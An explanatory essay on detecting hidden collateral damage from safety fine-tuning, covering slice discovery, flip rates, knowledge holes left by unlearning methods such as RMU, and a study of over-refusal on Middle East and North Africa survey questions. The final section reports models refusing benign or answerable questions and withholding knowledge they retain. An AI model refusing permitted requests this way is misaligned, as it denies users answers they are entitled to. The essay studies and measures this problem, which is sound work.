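# Finding Hidden Damage from Safety Fine-Tuning with Slice Discovery Methods

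## Why an unchanged average can hide damage to a subgroup

Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to make a language model safer, for instance by teaching it to decline to explain how to build a weapon. It can also make the model worse at things nobody wanted to change. This collateral damage may affect one narrow kind of harmless input while the model does as well as before on everything else. Slice discovery methods are algorithms that search a model's test results for groups of examples on which it does badly, without anyone labelling the groups beforehand. Researchers developed them largely on image classifiers. Their ability to find damage from safety fine-tuning depends first on what that damage looks like and why the usual checks miss it.

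### Safety fine-tuning and the usual checks

In refusal training, developers pair harmful prompts with refusals, mix these pairs into a larger set of ordinary questions and answers, and train the model to imitate all the examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that a training set with about 5% refusal pairs is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. The obvious side effect is over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests.

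In preference training, people or a model standing in for them choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the training makes similar answers more likely. It becomes safety training when the preferred answer to a dangerous question is the cautious one. The AI company Anthropic uses crowd workers to make these choices, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But preference training doesn't eliminate side effects. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three open models to refuse, using plain examples, examples with written-out reasoning, and preferences. No method made refusal both robust and easy to correct while also improving safety without reducing general capability.

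Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model, so that even a clever prompt that gets around a refusal cannot recover it. Developers choose a forget set (the material to remove, such as instructions for writing software exploits) and a retain set (material to keep), then adjust the model until it does badly on the first and still does well on the second. *ConceptGuard* (2026) cautions that current methods may only obscure the knowledge. Preserving everything else is also difficult because, as *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out, the model has to keep every fact unrelated to the target, which is a far larger set than the forget set and one that nobody has written down.

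So developers sample it, typically with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 academic subjects, which they run before and after the fine-tune. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) uses MMLU as a "sanity check" on what the model has kept, and *Learning What to Forget* (2026) counts a score at or above the original as preserved utility on that axis. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) divides the score after unlearning by the score before on each of five benchmarks and averages the ratios into one figure for retained utility, though it also reports the separate results. Large labs check more widely. Anthropic's report covers many capability benchmarks and a test of over-refusal on benign requests, and OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports fewer unnecessary refusals alongside safer handling of unsafe requests.

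Nearly all of these are aggregate scores, which are averaged over a whole test set. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) found that unlearning also degraded knowledge far from the forgotten topic, and it criticizes most earlier studies for reporting only aggregate scores or a limited set of probes. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) makes much the same criticism of how new model versions in general are evaluated.

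### The arithmetic

Suppose 200 questions in a 10,000-question test form a slice, a subset that shares some describable property, such as being about the safe storage of household chemicals. Before fine-tuning, the model answers 160 of them (80%) correctly, and afterwards it answers only 100 (50%) correctly. That is a serious loss for anyone who relies on the model for that subject, but 60 fewer correct answers out of 10,000 lower the average by only 0.6 percentage points.

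If the model gains 60 correct answers among the other 9,800 questions, its accuracy on them rises by about 0.6 points and the overall average stays the same.

In general, if the slice makes up a share *w* of the test,

change in average = *w* × (change inside the slice) + (1 − *w*) × (change outside it).

If *w* is 2%, even a drop from 100% to zero inside the slice lowers the average by only 2 points. A 2% slice is realistic. MMLU has 14,042 questions across 57 subjects, or about 246 per subject on average, and a 30-point loss across a subject of that size would lower the overall score by roughly half a point. Averaging MMLU with four other benchmarks shrinks the effect further. For a model that started at 65%, the half-point drop would shift the mean of five ratios by less than 0.002.

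A fine-tune can also easily produce an offsetting gain of 0.6 points without making the model any better. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) took one model's fixed set of answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from the text. Reported accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. That is an extreme case, on one model and one task, but a fine-tune that only made answers easier to extract could easily add 0.6 points.

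### Flips

A flip is a test item whose answer changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, between two versions of a model. The change in accuracy depends on the difference between the numbers of flips in each direction. The flip rate counts both, so it can be high even when accuracy doesn't change.

The measure comes from research on compression, which reduces the computing resources a model needs, usually by storing its internal numbers at lower precision. A compressed model is supposed to behave like the original, and developers had long taken equal benchmark scores as evidence that it did. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, counted the changed answers instead. Across seven benchmarks, six compression schemes stayed within about 2 points of the original's accuracy, while up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence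 Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, lists earlier related measures from 2019 and 2021.

Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right surprisingly cancel out. On a four-option question, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right, so random disturbance should do more harm than good. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the gap in probability between the model's top option and the runner-up. A slight disturbance can swap the two when the gap is small, and gaps are smaller on questions the model gets wrong. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, the average gap was 0.76 on right answers and 0.43 on wrong ones. One 4-bit compression scheme then changed 5.0% of that model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. The wrong answers that changed also became correct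 more often than the one time in three expected by chance, and the numbers of changes in each direction were roughly equal.

Singh's August 2026 audit shows how common this is. It covers 1,707 comparisons from public records, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The median share of items that flipped was 12%, while the median accuracy change was 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were identical, but in 128 of those the models still differed in which items they got right. In the most extreme case, a single MMLU subject with 198 questions, 34 questions (17.17%) went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right, so more than a third of the results changed while accuracy stayed the same. Singh rightly treats this example with caution, because exact ties are more likely in a small test and the model came from an older, noisier generation of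 compression.

Testing the average more rigorously would not help much. Singh calculates that, at the disagreement rates typical of compression, it takes about 2,164 MMLU questions to certify that two models are equivalent to within 2 points, and MMLU has more than enough. But the slice in the worked example lowered its model's overall score by only 0.6 points, well within that margin, so a model that had lost 30 points on one subject could correctly pass an equivalence test on the average.

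This evidence is about averages. Dutta and colleagues and Singh compared compressed models with their originals, and neither study measured the effects of training a model to refuse or forget, so their results can't be used to estimate how much collateral damage safety training does. A large number of flips also doesn't necessarily mean that a slice is damaged. The 34 questions that broke may have had nothing in common except narrow leads, in which case there is no group of users to warn and no specific problem to repair.

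Ordinary model upgrades provide a closer analogue. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared an older and a newer version of two small models on the same 2,000 questions, 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics, asking each model every question ten times. Llama 3.1 beat Llama 3 by 1.6 points overall, yet in physics more questions got reliably worse than got better. Qwen 3 beat Qwen 2.5 by 2.8 points overall but did worse in law. The law result is less certain, because chance alone could explain the total number of questions that worsened between the two Qwen models. Still, an overall gain with a loss concentrated in one subject is the pattern to worry about. Cacioli could detect it because the questions had subject labels, whereas slice discovery is for cases where no label identifies the harmed group.

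### What counts as damage to a slice

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give the standard definition of an underperforming slice. Score the model on each example, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model underperforms on slice *S* if

mean score inside *S* < mean score outside *S* − *ε*,

where *ε* is a margin that depends on the application. Eyuboglu and colleagues set it at 10 points of accuracy when they trained models for their experiments. The slice must also have coherence, which means that its members fit one description a person would recognise. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, call the same thing a blindspot and impose the same requirement. Without it the definition would be worthless, since any random handful of wrong answers has a mean score of zero.

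This describes one model at one moment. To find what a fine-tune did, the score of each item has to be a change:

*d* = score after the fine-tune − score before it.

With a single right-or-wrong answer, *d* is −1 for an item that went from right to wrong, +1 for one that went from wrong to right, and 0 for the rest. A slice of harmless inputs is damaged if its mean *d* is below zero and more than *ε* below the mean outside the slice. The mean must be below zero because a slice can trail the rest merely by missing out on a general improvement. The definition is limited to harmless inputs because unlearning is meant to lower the score on the forget set. In the worked example, the mean of *d* is −0.30 inside the slice and about +0.006 outside.

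The two definitions can disagree completely. Suppose the model scored 50% on a slice and 80% everywhere else, both before and after the fine-tune. A method that uses only the fine-tuned model's scores would rank this slice near the top of its list because it underperforms by 30 points, but *d* averages zero. The questions may be hard or the answer key may be wrong, but the weakness was there before the safety training, and undoing that training would not fix it. The opposite mistake, missing real damage, is worse. If a slice falls from 95% to 80% while the rest of the test stays at 80%, the same method would find no weak spot, even though the model has lost nearly a sixth of the answers it used to get right on that slice.

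Change scores from a single run are noisy. For the Llama pair, Cacioli found that a quarter of the flips in a one-shot comparison reflected no reliable change, and that the comparison missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed. It is better to run each item several times with each version and define *d* as the difference between the two proportions correct. Change scores also depend on where items started. Cacioli set aside the questions on which both versions scored exactly zero or ten out of ten. Of the rest, Llama 3 got 187 right at least eight times in ten. With Llama 3.1, 105 of these got reliably worse and none got reliably better. Scores that start this high can move almost only downward, so a search that groups items the old model usually got right will appear to find damage after almost any update. Cacioli's physics result carries some weight because this kind of drift does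 not depend on subject, and physics did not decline for the other pair.

Plumb and colleagues warn of a related mistake. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that returns only the misclassified 10% would suggest that the classifier always fails on such pictures. Judging a slice on every example that fits its description, including those the model got right, avoids this mistake. For a fine-tuned language model, those examples include the harmless questions whose answers fine-tuning did not damage.

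### How slice discovery usually works

*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure in four steps. First, the method turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. The numbers may come from inside the model under test or from a separate model. Second, many methods reduce the embedding from hundreds or thousands of dimensions to a handful, which generally makes groups easier to find. Third, a clustering algorithm sorts the inputs into groups. The most common choice is a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. Fourth, the method ranks the clusters by how badly the model does on them, and a person inspects the worst few and tries to say what their members share. The ranking rule varies. PlaneSpot (Plumb and colleagues) multiplies a cluster's error rate by its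 number of errors, so that a tiny cluster of failures does not outrank a large one. To look for damage from a fine-tune, the natural change is to rank by the mean of *d*. That changes only the last step, which can rank only the clusters that the earlier steps produce. If the embedding scatters the damaged questions among many clusters, each cluster will show a small loss and none will stand out.

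## Unlearning: harmless questions that models could no longer answer

All four steps start from a fixed set of test inputs. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) instead had language models write new questions. They looked for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards, and found many, even in a model whose MMLU score had barely changed. Their most striking number is easy to misread without knowing how they got it.

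### How the search worked

Ko and colleagues call such a failure a knowledge hole, and they set four conditions for one:

1. The prompt is a proper question.
2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. Nothing in the forget set would help to answer it.

The last condition separates side effects from the forgetting that developers intended, but it also excludes some harmless questions. For example, a question about what COVID-19 is doesn't count if the forget set explains it. Users may therefore lose more harmless answers than the study counted. But some questions that did count, such as one about standard protocols for inactivating viruses, are close enough to dangerous material that a cautious developer might not mind losing the answers.

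The study used two forget sets. One held 50 harmful examples about subjects such as drugs and weapons, from the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. The other held 200 biology texts from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

The simpler of the two probes tests what Ko and colleagues call adjacent knowledge. A language model picks four or five key terms from each item in the forget set and writes a safe, general question about each term. In the example they gave the model, instructions for a pipe bomb lead to questions about what pipes do in plumbing and how farmers use potassium nitrate. This produced 200 questions from the drugs-and-weapons set and 1,000 from the biology set. This step doesn't use the unlearned model, so its failures couldn't influence the choice of questions.

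The other probe does pick questions for that reason. It uses reinforcement learning, which means training a model by rewarding some of its outputs more than others. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model takes a starting question and writes a new one, the unlearned model answers it, and a judge model scores the result:

- *J* = 0 if the question is invalid;
- *J* = 10 if the question is valid and the answer is gibberish;
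- *J* = a score from 0 to 9 in all other cases, higher for worse answers.

If *J* were the whole reward, the question-writer could find one broken question and repeat it forever. The full reward is therefore

*R* equals *J* plus bonuses for new wording, new meaning and varied output, minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

Some of the starting questions come from the adjacent probe, where the unlearned model already fails often enough for the search to learn from those failures. Others come from the retained material and steer the search towards other subjects. Ko and colleagues kept every question that scored 10 at any point in training.

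This reward doesn't depend on the original model, so the search could have found many questions that were too hard even before unlearning. That mostly didn't happen, as the original models averaged between 5.9 and 7.7 out of 10 on the questions that remained.

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then removed invalid questions and any that an item in the forget set could help answer. A further step thinned out near-duplicates among the searched questions. The biology texts contained so much ordinary science that only 105 of their 1,000 adjacent questions remained. Of 1,627 searched questions for the biology model, 359 passed the filter and 75 remained after thinning. For the drugs-and-weapons set, 161 adjacent questions remained, along with 300 to 350 searched questions for each unlearning method.

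### What the models lost

Ko and colleagues tested four unlearning methods. For the biology material, they used RMU, with a version of the model Zephyr-7B that RMU's developers released. RMU disrupts the model's internal activity on hazardous text while keeping it steady on retained text.

The other three methods ran on Mistral-7B-Instruct with the drugs-and-weapons set. LLMU and GAKL use gradient ascent, which is ordinary training run in reverse to make the harmful answers less likely. LLMU also trains normally on retained text and on harmful prompts paired with irrelevant answers, whereas GAKL penalizes changes to the model's predictions on retained text. NPOGD treats the harmful answers as the rejected option in preference training and trains normally on the retained text.

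A judge model graded every answer from 1 to 10, and a 1 usually meant an incomplete answer or gibberish. The table includes MT-Bench, a standard set of open-ended questions whose answers a judge model also grades out of 10.

| Method | MMLU | MT-Bench | Adjacent questions scoring 1 | Searched questions scoring 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.585 → 0.574 | 7.26 → 6.96 | 0% → 45.7% | 0% → 98.7% |
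| NPOGD | 0.535 → 0.536 | 6.70 → 6.04 | 0% → 31.7% | 1% → 82.3% |
| LLMU | 0.535 → 0.512 | 6.70 → 5.08 | 0% → 38.5% | 0.3% → 89.4% |
| GAKL | 0.535 → 0.516 | 6.70 → 5.49 | 0% → 75.2% | 0.6% → 89.4% |

RMU is the clearest case of hidden damage. Its MMLU score fell by about one point, yet 48 of the 105 adjacent questions got the lowest possible grade. When asked how virology relates to other sciences, the model produced a string of unconnected words. MMLU includes virology, so scoring each subject separately might have caught some of this damage. But MMLU only requires the model to choose among four options, and a model may still be able to do that on a subject it can no longer write a sentence about. Ko and colleagues used open-ended questions partly for this reason.

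The benchmarks detected damage from the other methods better than the study's framing suggests. After unlearning with LLMU, the model lost 1.6 points on MT-Bench and 11 percentage points on ARC-easy, a set of school science questions. A developer who ran those tests would have known that something was wrong with the model, but not what it was.

The 98.7% figure means that 74 of the 75 questions found by the search got the lowest grade. It doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use, or even on harmless questions about viruses, because the search kept only questions that had already produced gibberish. A successful search will give a figure near 100% whether the model fails on one harmless question in three or one in a million.

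Another of the study's own experiments makes this plain. Ko and colleagues ran the search on LLMU at three points in its training:

| Training step | Harmful answers | Adjacent questions scoring 1 | Average grade, searched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54% | 0% | 1.71 |
| 600 | 4% | 0.6% | 1.27 |
| 740 | 0% | 38.5% | 1.13 |

At step 400 the model handled the adjacent questions about as well as the original did, but the search still found questions on which its answers averaged 1.71 out of 10. Unlike the adjacent grades, the searched grades hardly distinguish a nearly undamaged model from a badly damaged one. The adjacent grades also show that almost all of the adjacent damage in this run occurred as the last 4% of harmful answers were removed, so a developer willing to stop at step 600 would have avoided most of it.

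The 45.7% for RMU is therefore the better number, though it is still very bad. It covers only the topics closest to the forgotten biology, and with 105 questions the sampling error is roughly ten points either way.

The questions found by search better show where a model fails. For RMU, they stayed close to viruses, vaccines and related research. For the other three methods, they extended to cooking, mythology, history and entertainment, although the forget set was about drugs and weapons. The GAKL model could not answer how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, and the NPOGD model could not answer how to catch a butterfly. A keyword probe would probably not have produced either question.

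Ko and colleagues also repeated the LLMU experiment with three training runs and three judge models, this time updating all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on. MT-Bench barely changed (6.70 to 6.62), and between 21% and 24% of adjacent answers got the lowest grade, depending on the judge, so the result doesn't depend on a single judge. The amount of damage can vary widely between runs of the same recipe, however. The average adjacent grade was 5.24 with a standard deviation of 2.05, compared with a standard deviation of 0.12 for the original model, so most of the spread must come from the unlearning itself.

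### Attempts to repair the damage

The obvious fix is to train the model on the questions it can no longer answer. Ko and colleagues tried this with LLMU in two ways.

In one experiment, they fine-tuned the unlearned model on the holes they had found. Ordinary training on good answers eliminated the lowest grades on the adjacent questions, but harmful answers came back on 10% of the forget set, and a new search found more holes. Training the model to match the original model's predictions worked better on the new holes, where only 15% of answers got the lowest grade. But it brought back harmful answers on 90% of the forget set, so it had mostly undone the unlearning.

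In the other, they added the holes to the retain set and ran the unlearning again, for three rounds. Harmful answers stayed at zero. The share of adjacent questions with the lowest grade fell from 38.5% to 8.1%, rose to 65.2%, then fell to 27.6%, even though the retain set included 100 of those questions. Each round's new search also found failures, with 87% to 95% getting the lowest grade.

Ko and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion, with new failures under the old ones. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, though they may be right. A new search will find failures in almost any model, and the swings between rounds could be largely chance, given how much LLMU varies from run to run. The new retain set also had room for only 117 of the 817 general questions that had protected the model before. A more telling result is that 62% of the 600 searched questions added to the retain set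 still scored below 2 after a round of training meant to preserve them, down from 90%. If training can't preserve a model's answers to the exact questions in its retain set, adding more questions won't be enough.

### Newer methods with smaller side effects

Changing the unlearning method itself has worked better. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *RA²* that RMU goes wrong because it pushes the model's internal state on hazardous text away from its original position without controlling where the state ends up. RMU also pushes the state on harmless prompts that resemble hazardous text, moving it into a region that the model's later layers can't interpret. RA² instead pulls the state towards the nearest states that retained text produces.

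To test this, Ling and colleagues put a WMDP question before an ordinary MMLU question and graded only the MMLU answer. The original Zephyr-7B got 55.9% right. After RMU it got 29.5%, little better than guessing among four options, and after RA² it got 42.2%. The two methods scored almost the same on plain MMLU, at 56.5% and 56.6%. When the researchers changed RA² only to make it push instead of pull, plain MMLU stayed at about 57% but the score on the combined prompts fell to 24%, which is good evidence for the diagnosis. Still, RA² removes only about half of the damage that RMU does on this test, and on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, the score fell from 73.0% to 50.6%.

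Peleg and colleagues built a more detailed test. For each forgotten topic, such as the *Challenger* disaster, it has 16 tiers of retained questions, from other facts about the same space shuttle to distant subjects. It also has questions that share only a word with the topic (how deep is Challenger Deep?) or only a sentence form (how many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish?). They made a small Llama model forget four topics in turn. With an existing method, JensUn, MMLU rose from 58.0% to 58.9% while accuracy on the closest tier fell from 44.0% to 25.3%. With their own method, JensUn++, MMLU was 57.8% and accuracy on the closest tier fell only to 38.7%. Across all the retained questions, JensUn++ lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on this model and 3.0 on another, while forgetting was nearly complete.

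*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recovery so far, in models that handle images as well as text. Its harmless test prompts took the structure of answers in the forget set, such as a list of step-by-step instructions, and applied it to subjects like gardening. On these prompts, RMU cut the quality of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses from 7.17 to 1.47 out of 10, although a general benchmark score rose slightly. The paper's new method, SPAR, kept quality at 7.07 and blocked every attempt to get harmful content. SPAR also preserved quality on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but attempts to get harmful content from that model succeeded 80% of the time, up from 17% before any unlearning.

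*Where, What, and How to Forget* reports that its method kept 95% to 96% of general utility on three models, compared with 87% to 88% for gradient ascent at a similar level of forgetting. This is a clear improvement in average performance, but it is little evidence that the method avoids knowledge holes, because the evaluation used only fixed benchmarks such as MMLU, and RMU also showed little damage on those.

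### How far the damage spreads

Several of these tests measure damage close to the forgotten material. Su and colleagues measured how far the damage spreads. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics, drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic, and unlearned each of the 100 sets separately. After each run, they compared the unlearned model with the original on the forgotten passages, other passages from the same topic, and passages from the other nine topics.

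Su and colleagues mainly measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. After gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose to 5.2 times its original value on the forgotten passages, 3.8 times on other passages about the same topic and 2.4 times on other topics. The order was the same for two models and three unlearning methods. Perplexity can rise without the model losing knowledge, so they also wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages and tested the gradient-ascent Llama model on them. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on forgotten material, 3.6 points on the same topic and 2.9 points on other topics.

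Damage shrinks with distance, but the loss of accuracy had almost stopped shrinking by the edge of the topic. Gradient ascent is also a crude method that does nothing to protect retained text. The two gentler methods, NPO and UNDIAL, had smaller side effects but also produced much weaker forgetting, raising perplexity on the forgotten passages by only 5% to 65%.

RMU wasn't among the methods they tried, but *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) includes it in a comparison of 12 methods on WMDP material. On the paper's main measure of internal change, RMU shifted the model by 7.05% on forgotten text, 6.04% on closely related text and 0.24% on generic text. That fits Ko and colleagues' finding that RMU's failures stayed near virology, and it would also explain why scores on a general benchmark hardly change. Several other methods, including a form of preference training, changed the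 model at least as much on related text as on the text they were supposed to remove.

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) explains the effect mathematically in simple models, measuring damage against a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten data. The reason is easy to see in linear regression, where the prediction for an input *x* is the dot product of *x* with a list of weights. A step of gradient ascent on a forgotten example *f* changes the weights by some multiple *c* of *f*. The prediction for any other example *q* then changes by

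*c* × (*f* · *q*).

The dot product *f* · *q* is large when the two examples point in similar directions and zero when they are at right angles, so forgetting mostly damages similar examples. A language model is far more complicated, and its internal representations determine which inputs count as similar. Those representations may not match a person's idea of related topics, which could be how forgetting about drugs affects questions about folklore.

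### What a fixed test cannot contain

A slice discovery method that clusters a fixed test set can only find groups of questions within that set. If the set has no questions about identifying mushrooms, the method can't reveal that the model can no longer answer them, whatever embedding or ranking rule it uses.

Even a large benchmark can contain too few questions on a rare topic. If a topic accounts for one in 10,000 of the questions people ask, a random sample of those questions as large as MMLU would contain 1.4 on that topic on average, and would have about a one-in-four chance of containing none. One or two questions would be far too few to form a cluster.

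The test can also cover the right subject with questions in a form that doesn't reveal the failure. Ling and colleagues used ordinary MMLU questions, and when these stood alone, the RMU model answered them almost as well as it had before unlearning. The failure appeared only when hazardous text came before the question. Clustering the plain MMLU results would not find this failure, even though the set includes every question involved.

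A search that writes new questions doesn't have this limit, which is a big advantage for finding damage from unlearning. But it doesn't measure how common a failure is, and it depends on a judge model to decide which questions are valid and which answers are bad. Each search also adapts to one model, so comparing two models on the questions found for each is meaningless. For example, RMU's 98.7% and NPOGD's 82.3% don't show that RMU did more harm.

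A search also returns individual failing prompts rather than a slice. Ko and colleagues had GPT-4o mini propose topic labels for the searched questions and assign each question to one, and from these labels they reported that failures extended to cooking questions. But the cooking label included only questions the model had failed on, so the results don't show whether the model is bad at cooking questions generally or only at a few odd ones. This is the same mistake as judging a classifier on photographs of zebras with people by looking only at the ones it got wrong.

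The fix takes fairly little work. Once the search has suggested a topic, someone can write new questions about it without looking at the model's answers, ask both versions of the model, and calculate the mean of *d*, the change in score. The new questions then test the hypothesis that came from the search. The adjacent probe already comes close to this because its questions depend only on the forget set, which is why its numbers are so much easier to interpret.

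### Choosing which questions to add

Nobody can write new questions about everything, so it would help to know in advance where the damage is likely to be. Su and colleagues tried to predict it. For each pair of a forget set and an evaluation set, their target was

*ρ* = log(perplexity ratio on the evaluation set) / log(perplexity ratio on the forget set),

where each ratio is perplexity after unlearning divided by perplexity before. A value of 0 means no collateral damage and 1 means the evaluation set suffered as much as the target. The Llama averages above give about 0.8 for the same topic and 0.5 for the others. The predictors were 80 features of the two sets of text, such as their length, their variety and the distance between their average embeddings. That distance was the strongest single feature.

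The predictions were fairly good. When Su and colleagues left out one topic at a time, the best of three statistical models explained between 53% and 87% of the variation in damage, depending on the language model and unlearning method. On a tenth topic, held out entirely, the best explained between 58% and 89%. But these ranges use the best statistical model for each case, and which one was best varied. For gradient ascent on Qwen2.5-7B, one statistical model explained 87% of the variation in the leave-one-out test but only 26% on the tenth topic.

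The ranking matters more than the exact values for choosing questions, but the reported results on ranking conflict. Su and colleagues report in one place that the rank correlation between predicted and actual damage for UNDIAL is at least 0.86 on both language models. In another place they report 0.59 on Llama, apparently under the same procedure. I would trust the lower figure until someone explains the difference.

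Even the lower figure would help a tester decide where to look first. But the predictor was trained on 90 unlearning runs for each combination of language model and method, and few developers would do that many just to plan a test. Distance alone requires no such runs, and on Llama it gave rank correlations of 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for NPO and 0.60 for UNDIAL. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found the same pattern for individual examples, with the model's output deteriorating more on retained examples that were closer to the forget set. Its method uses this pattern to protect nearby examples more heavily during unlearning, and a tester could use it to pick questions.

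Developers can also partly predict the damage from the forget set. *UPCORE* (2025) found that the more the model's internal representations of a forget set varied, the more general performance suffered. A developer with a varied forget set should therefore plan to test more widely.

Ranking questions by semantic distance from the forget set would miss some of the damage, though. Peleg and colleagues found that RMU reacted to the capitalized word "Challenger" whatever the question was about, but not to the lowercase word. A question about the depth of the Challenger Deep has little to do with a space disaster, so the ranking would put it near the bottom. The test needs separate groups for questions that share names and phrases with the forget set and for prompts that combine hazardous and harmless text.

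Small losses on topics far from the forget set can add up to more lost answers than the loss on the forgotten topic itself. On a test of 10,000 questions spread evenly over Su and colleagues' ten topics, the accuracy drops they reported would mean 36 fewer right answers on the forgotten topic's 1,000 questions and 261 fewer on the other 9,000. No whole topic would count as a damaged slice, because a loss of 3.6 points on the forgotten topic against 2.9 elsewhere is far below the 10-point margin that Eyuboglu and colleagues used. If the distant loss is concentrated in narrower subjects, only questions on those subjects will show it.

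A sensible plan would choose some test questions that are close to the forget set, in meaning or in wording, and draw the rest at random from the harmless questions that people actually ask. The two groups need separate averages, because a test with a large share of high-risk questions will overstate how much an ordinary user loses.

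## Refusal training: costs that differ by language and cultural topic

After unlearning, a model may answer a harmless question with gibberish, whereas refusal training may make it decline a question it could still answer well. Neither response helps the user, but the two failures need different repairs, and some common scoring methods don't count refusals as failures.

### Refusals on sensitive survey questions

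In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) looked for unnecessary refusals in 26 models. They used 864 questions from two opinion surveys, the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, with about 1.5 million responses from people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. The models had to answer as a person from a given country would. Asking a model in the role of a Libyan whether homosexuality is justifiable therefore tests what it knows about Libyan opinion.

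The researchers sorted the questions into three tiers by how likely safety training was to target the topic:

- 47 benign questions, such as how important family is in life;
- 788 moderate questions, which involve values but are not direct targets of safety training;
- 29 sensitive questions, on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance.

The "safety tax" is the refusal rate on sensitive questions minus the refusal rate on benign ones. The instruction-tuned models, those trained as assistants, refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of benign ones, a tax of 11.5 points. ALLaM, a model specialized in Arabic, had the highest tax at 37.6 points. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than benign ones, so safety training does not always produce a large tax.

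The safety tax compares two groups of questions on one model, so it can't show when the refusals appeared. To find that out, Zahraei and colleagues compared successive training stages of several models, including the open model OLMo 3. They scored each answer by

agreement = 1 − |model's answer − average human answer| / (highest option − lowest option).

On a scale from 1 to 4, an answer of 2 scores 0.67 if the average person answers 3. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 gave these results on the sensitive questions:

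| Stage | Refusal rate | Agreement, answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| Preference training | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, the refusal rate in the sensitive tier rose from 9.3% to 35.7%, while the answers the model still gave became slightly more accurate. An average over all 864 questions would hide the rise in refusals almost completely. The sensitive tier is only 3.4% of the questions, so the rise adds less than one percentage point to the overall refusal rate.

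The comparison is less dramatic when it starts from the base model, which already failed to answer 20.5% of the time. Many of those "refusals" were probably rambling, since a base model has not been trained as an assistant. It is also unclear how much of the later rise comes from safety training, because the table measures the effect of everything the developers did at each stage. The biggest jump came in the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check.

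Accuracy on the questions a model still answers can also be misleading, because it rises when the model starts refusing questions it used to get wrong, even if its other answers don't improve. Zahraei and colleagues checked for this in the smaller, 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 by using only items the model had answered at all four training stages. Agreement on these items still rose from 0.513 in the base model to 0.581 after preference training, so skipped questions alone don't explain the improvement in this model.

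### Lost knowledge and withheld knowledge

Knowledge is lost if no reasonable prompt or adjustment gets the right answer out of the model, and withheld if the model can still produce the answer but refuses to. One way to distinguish lost from withheld knowledge is to reduce refusals without teaching the model anything, then check whether the new answers are right.

The simplest way to do this is to rephrase the question. When Zahraei and colleagues asked how an average person from a country would respond, instead of telling the model to imagine being that person, the refusal rate on sensitive questions fell from 24.1% to 17.6%. For example, one version of OLMo 3 refused to say, in the role of a Jordanian, whether university matters more for boys than for girls. When asked about the average Jordanian, it gave the survey's average answer. Zahraei and colleagues selected this example as a success,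 but the model's answer would be hard to explain if training had erased the knowledge.

Even when a model begins a refusal, it assigns some probability to each of the numbered answers. Zahraei and colleagues also examined the average answer implied by these probabilities. On sensitive questions, the implied answers had an agreement of 0.718 when models refused, compared with 0.690 for the answers models gave when they didn't refuse. The researchers call this an "alignment veto", in which safety training blocks answers that are better than the ones it allows.

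The claim that the blocked answers are better is weakly supported. The gap between refused and answered cases of the same question was 0.025, or less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. Reversing the order of the answer options moved a question's score by 0.147 on average, though not consistently in one direction. The gap in average answers also disappeared on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions. But if the blocked answers are only as good as the ones the model gives, the knowledge has still survived and the model is withholding useful answers.

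Experiments that directly change a model's internal activity support the same conclusion. In a version of the open model Tulu 3, researchers took cases where the model answered a question for one country but refused it for another. Copying internal activity from the answered case into the refused one turned 42 of 48 refusals into answers, while copying in the other direction turned only 7 of 48 answers into refusals. The experiment covered only 8 of the 29 sensitive questions, and although it shows that refusal can be switched off, it doesn't show that the resulting answers are correct.

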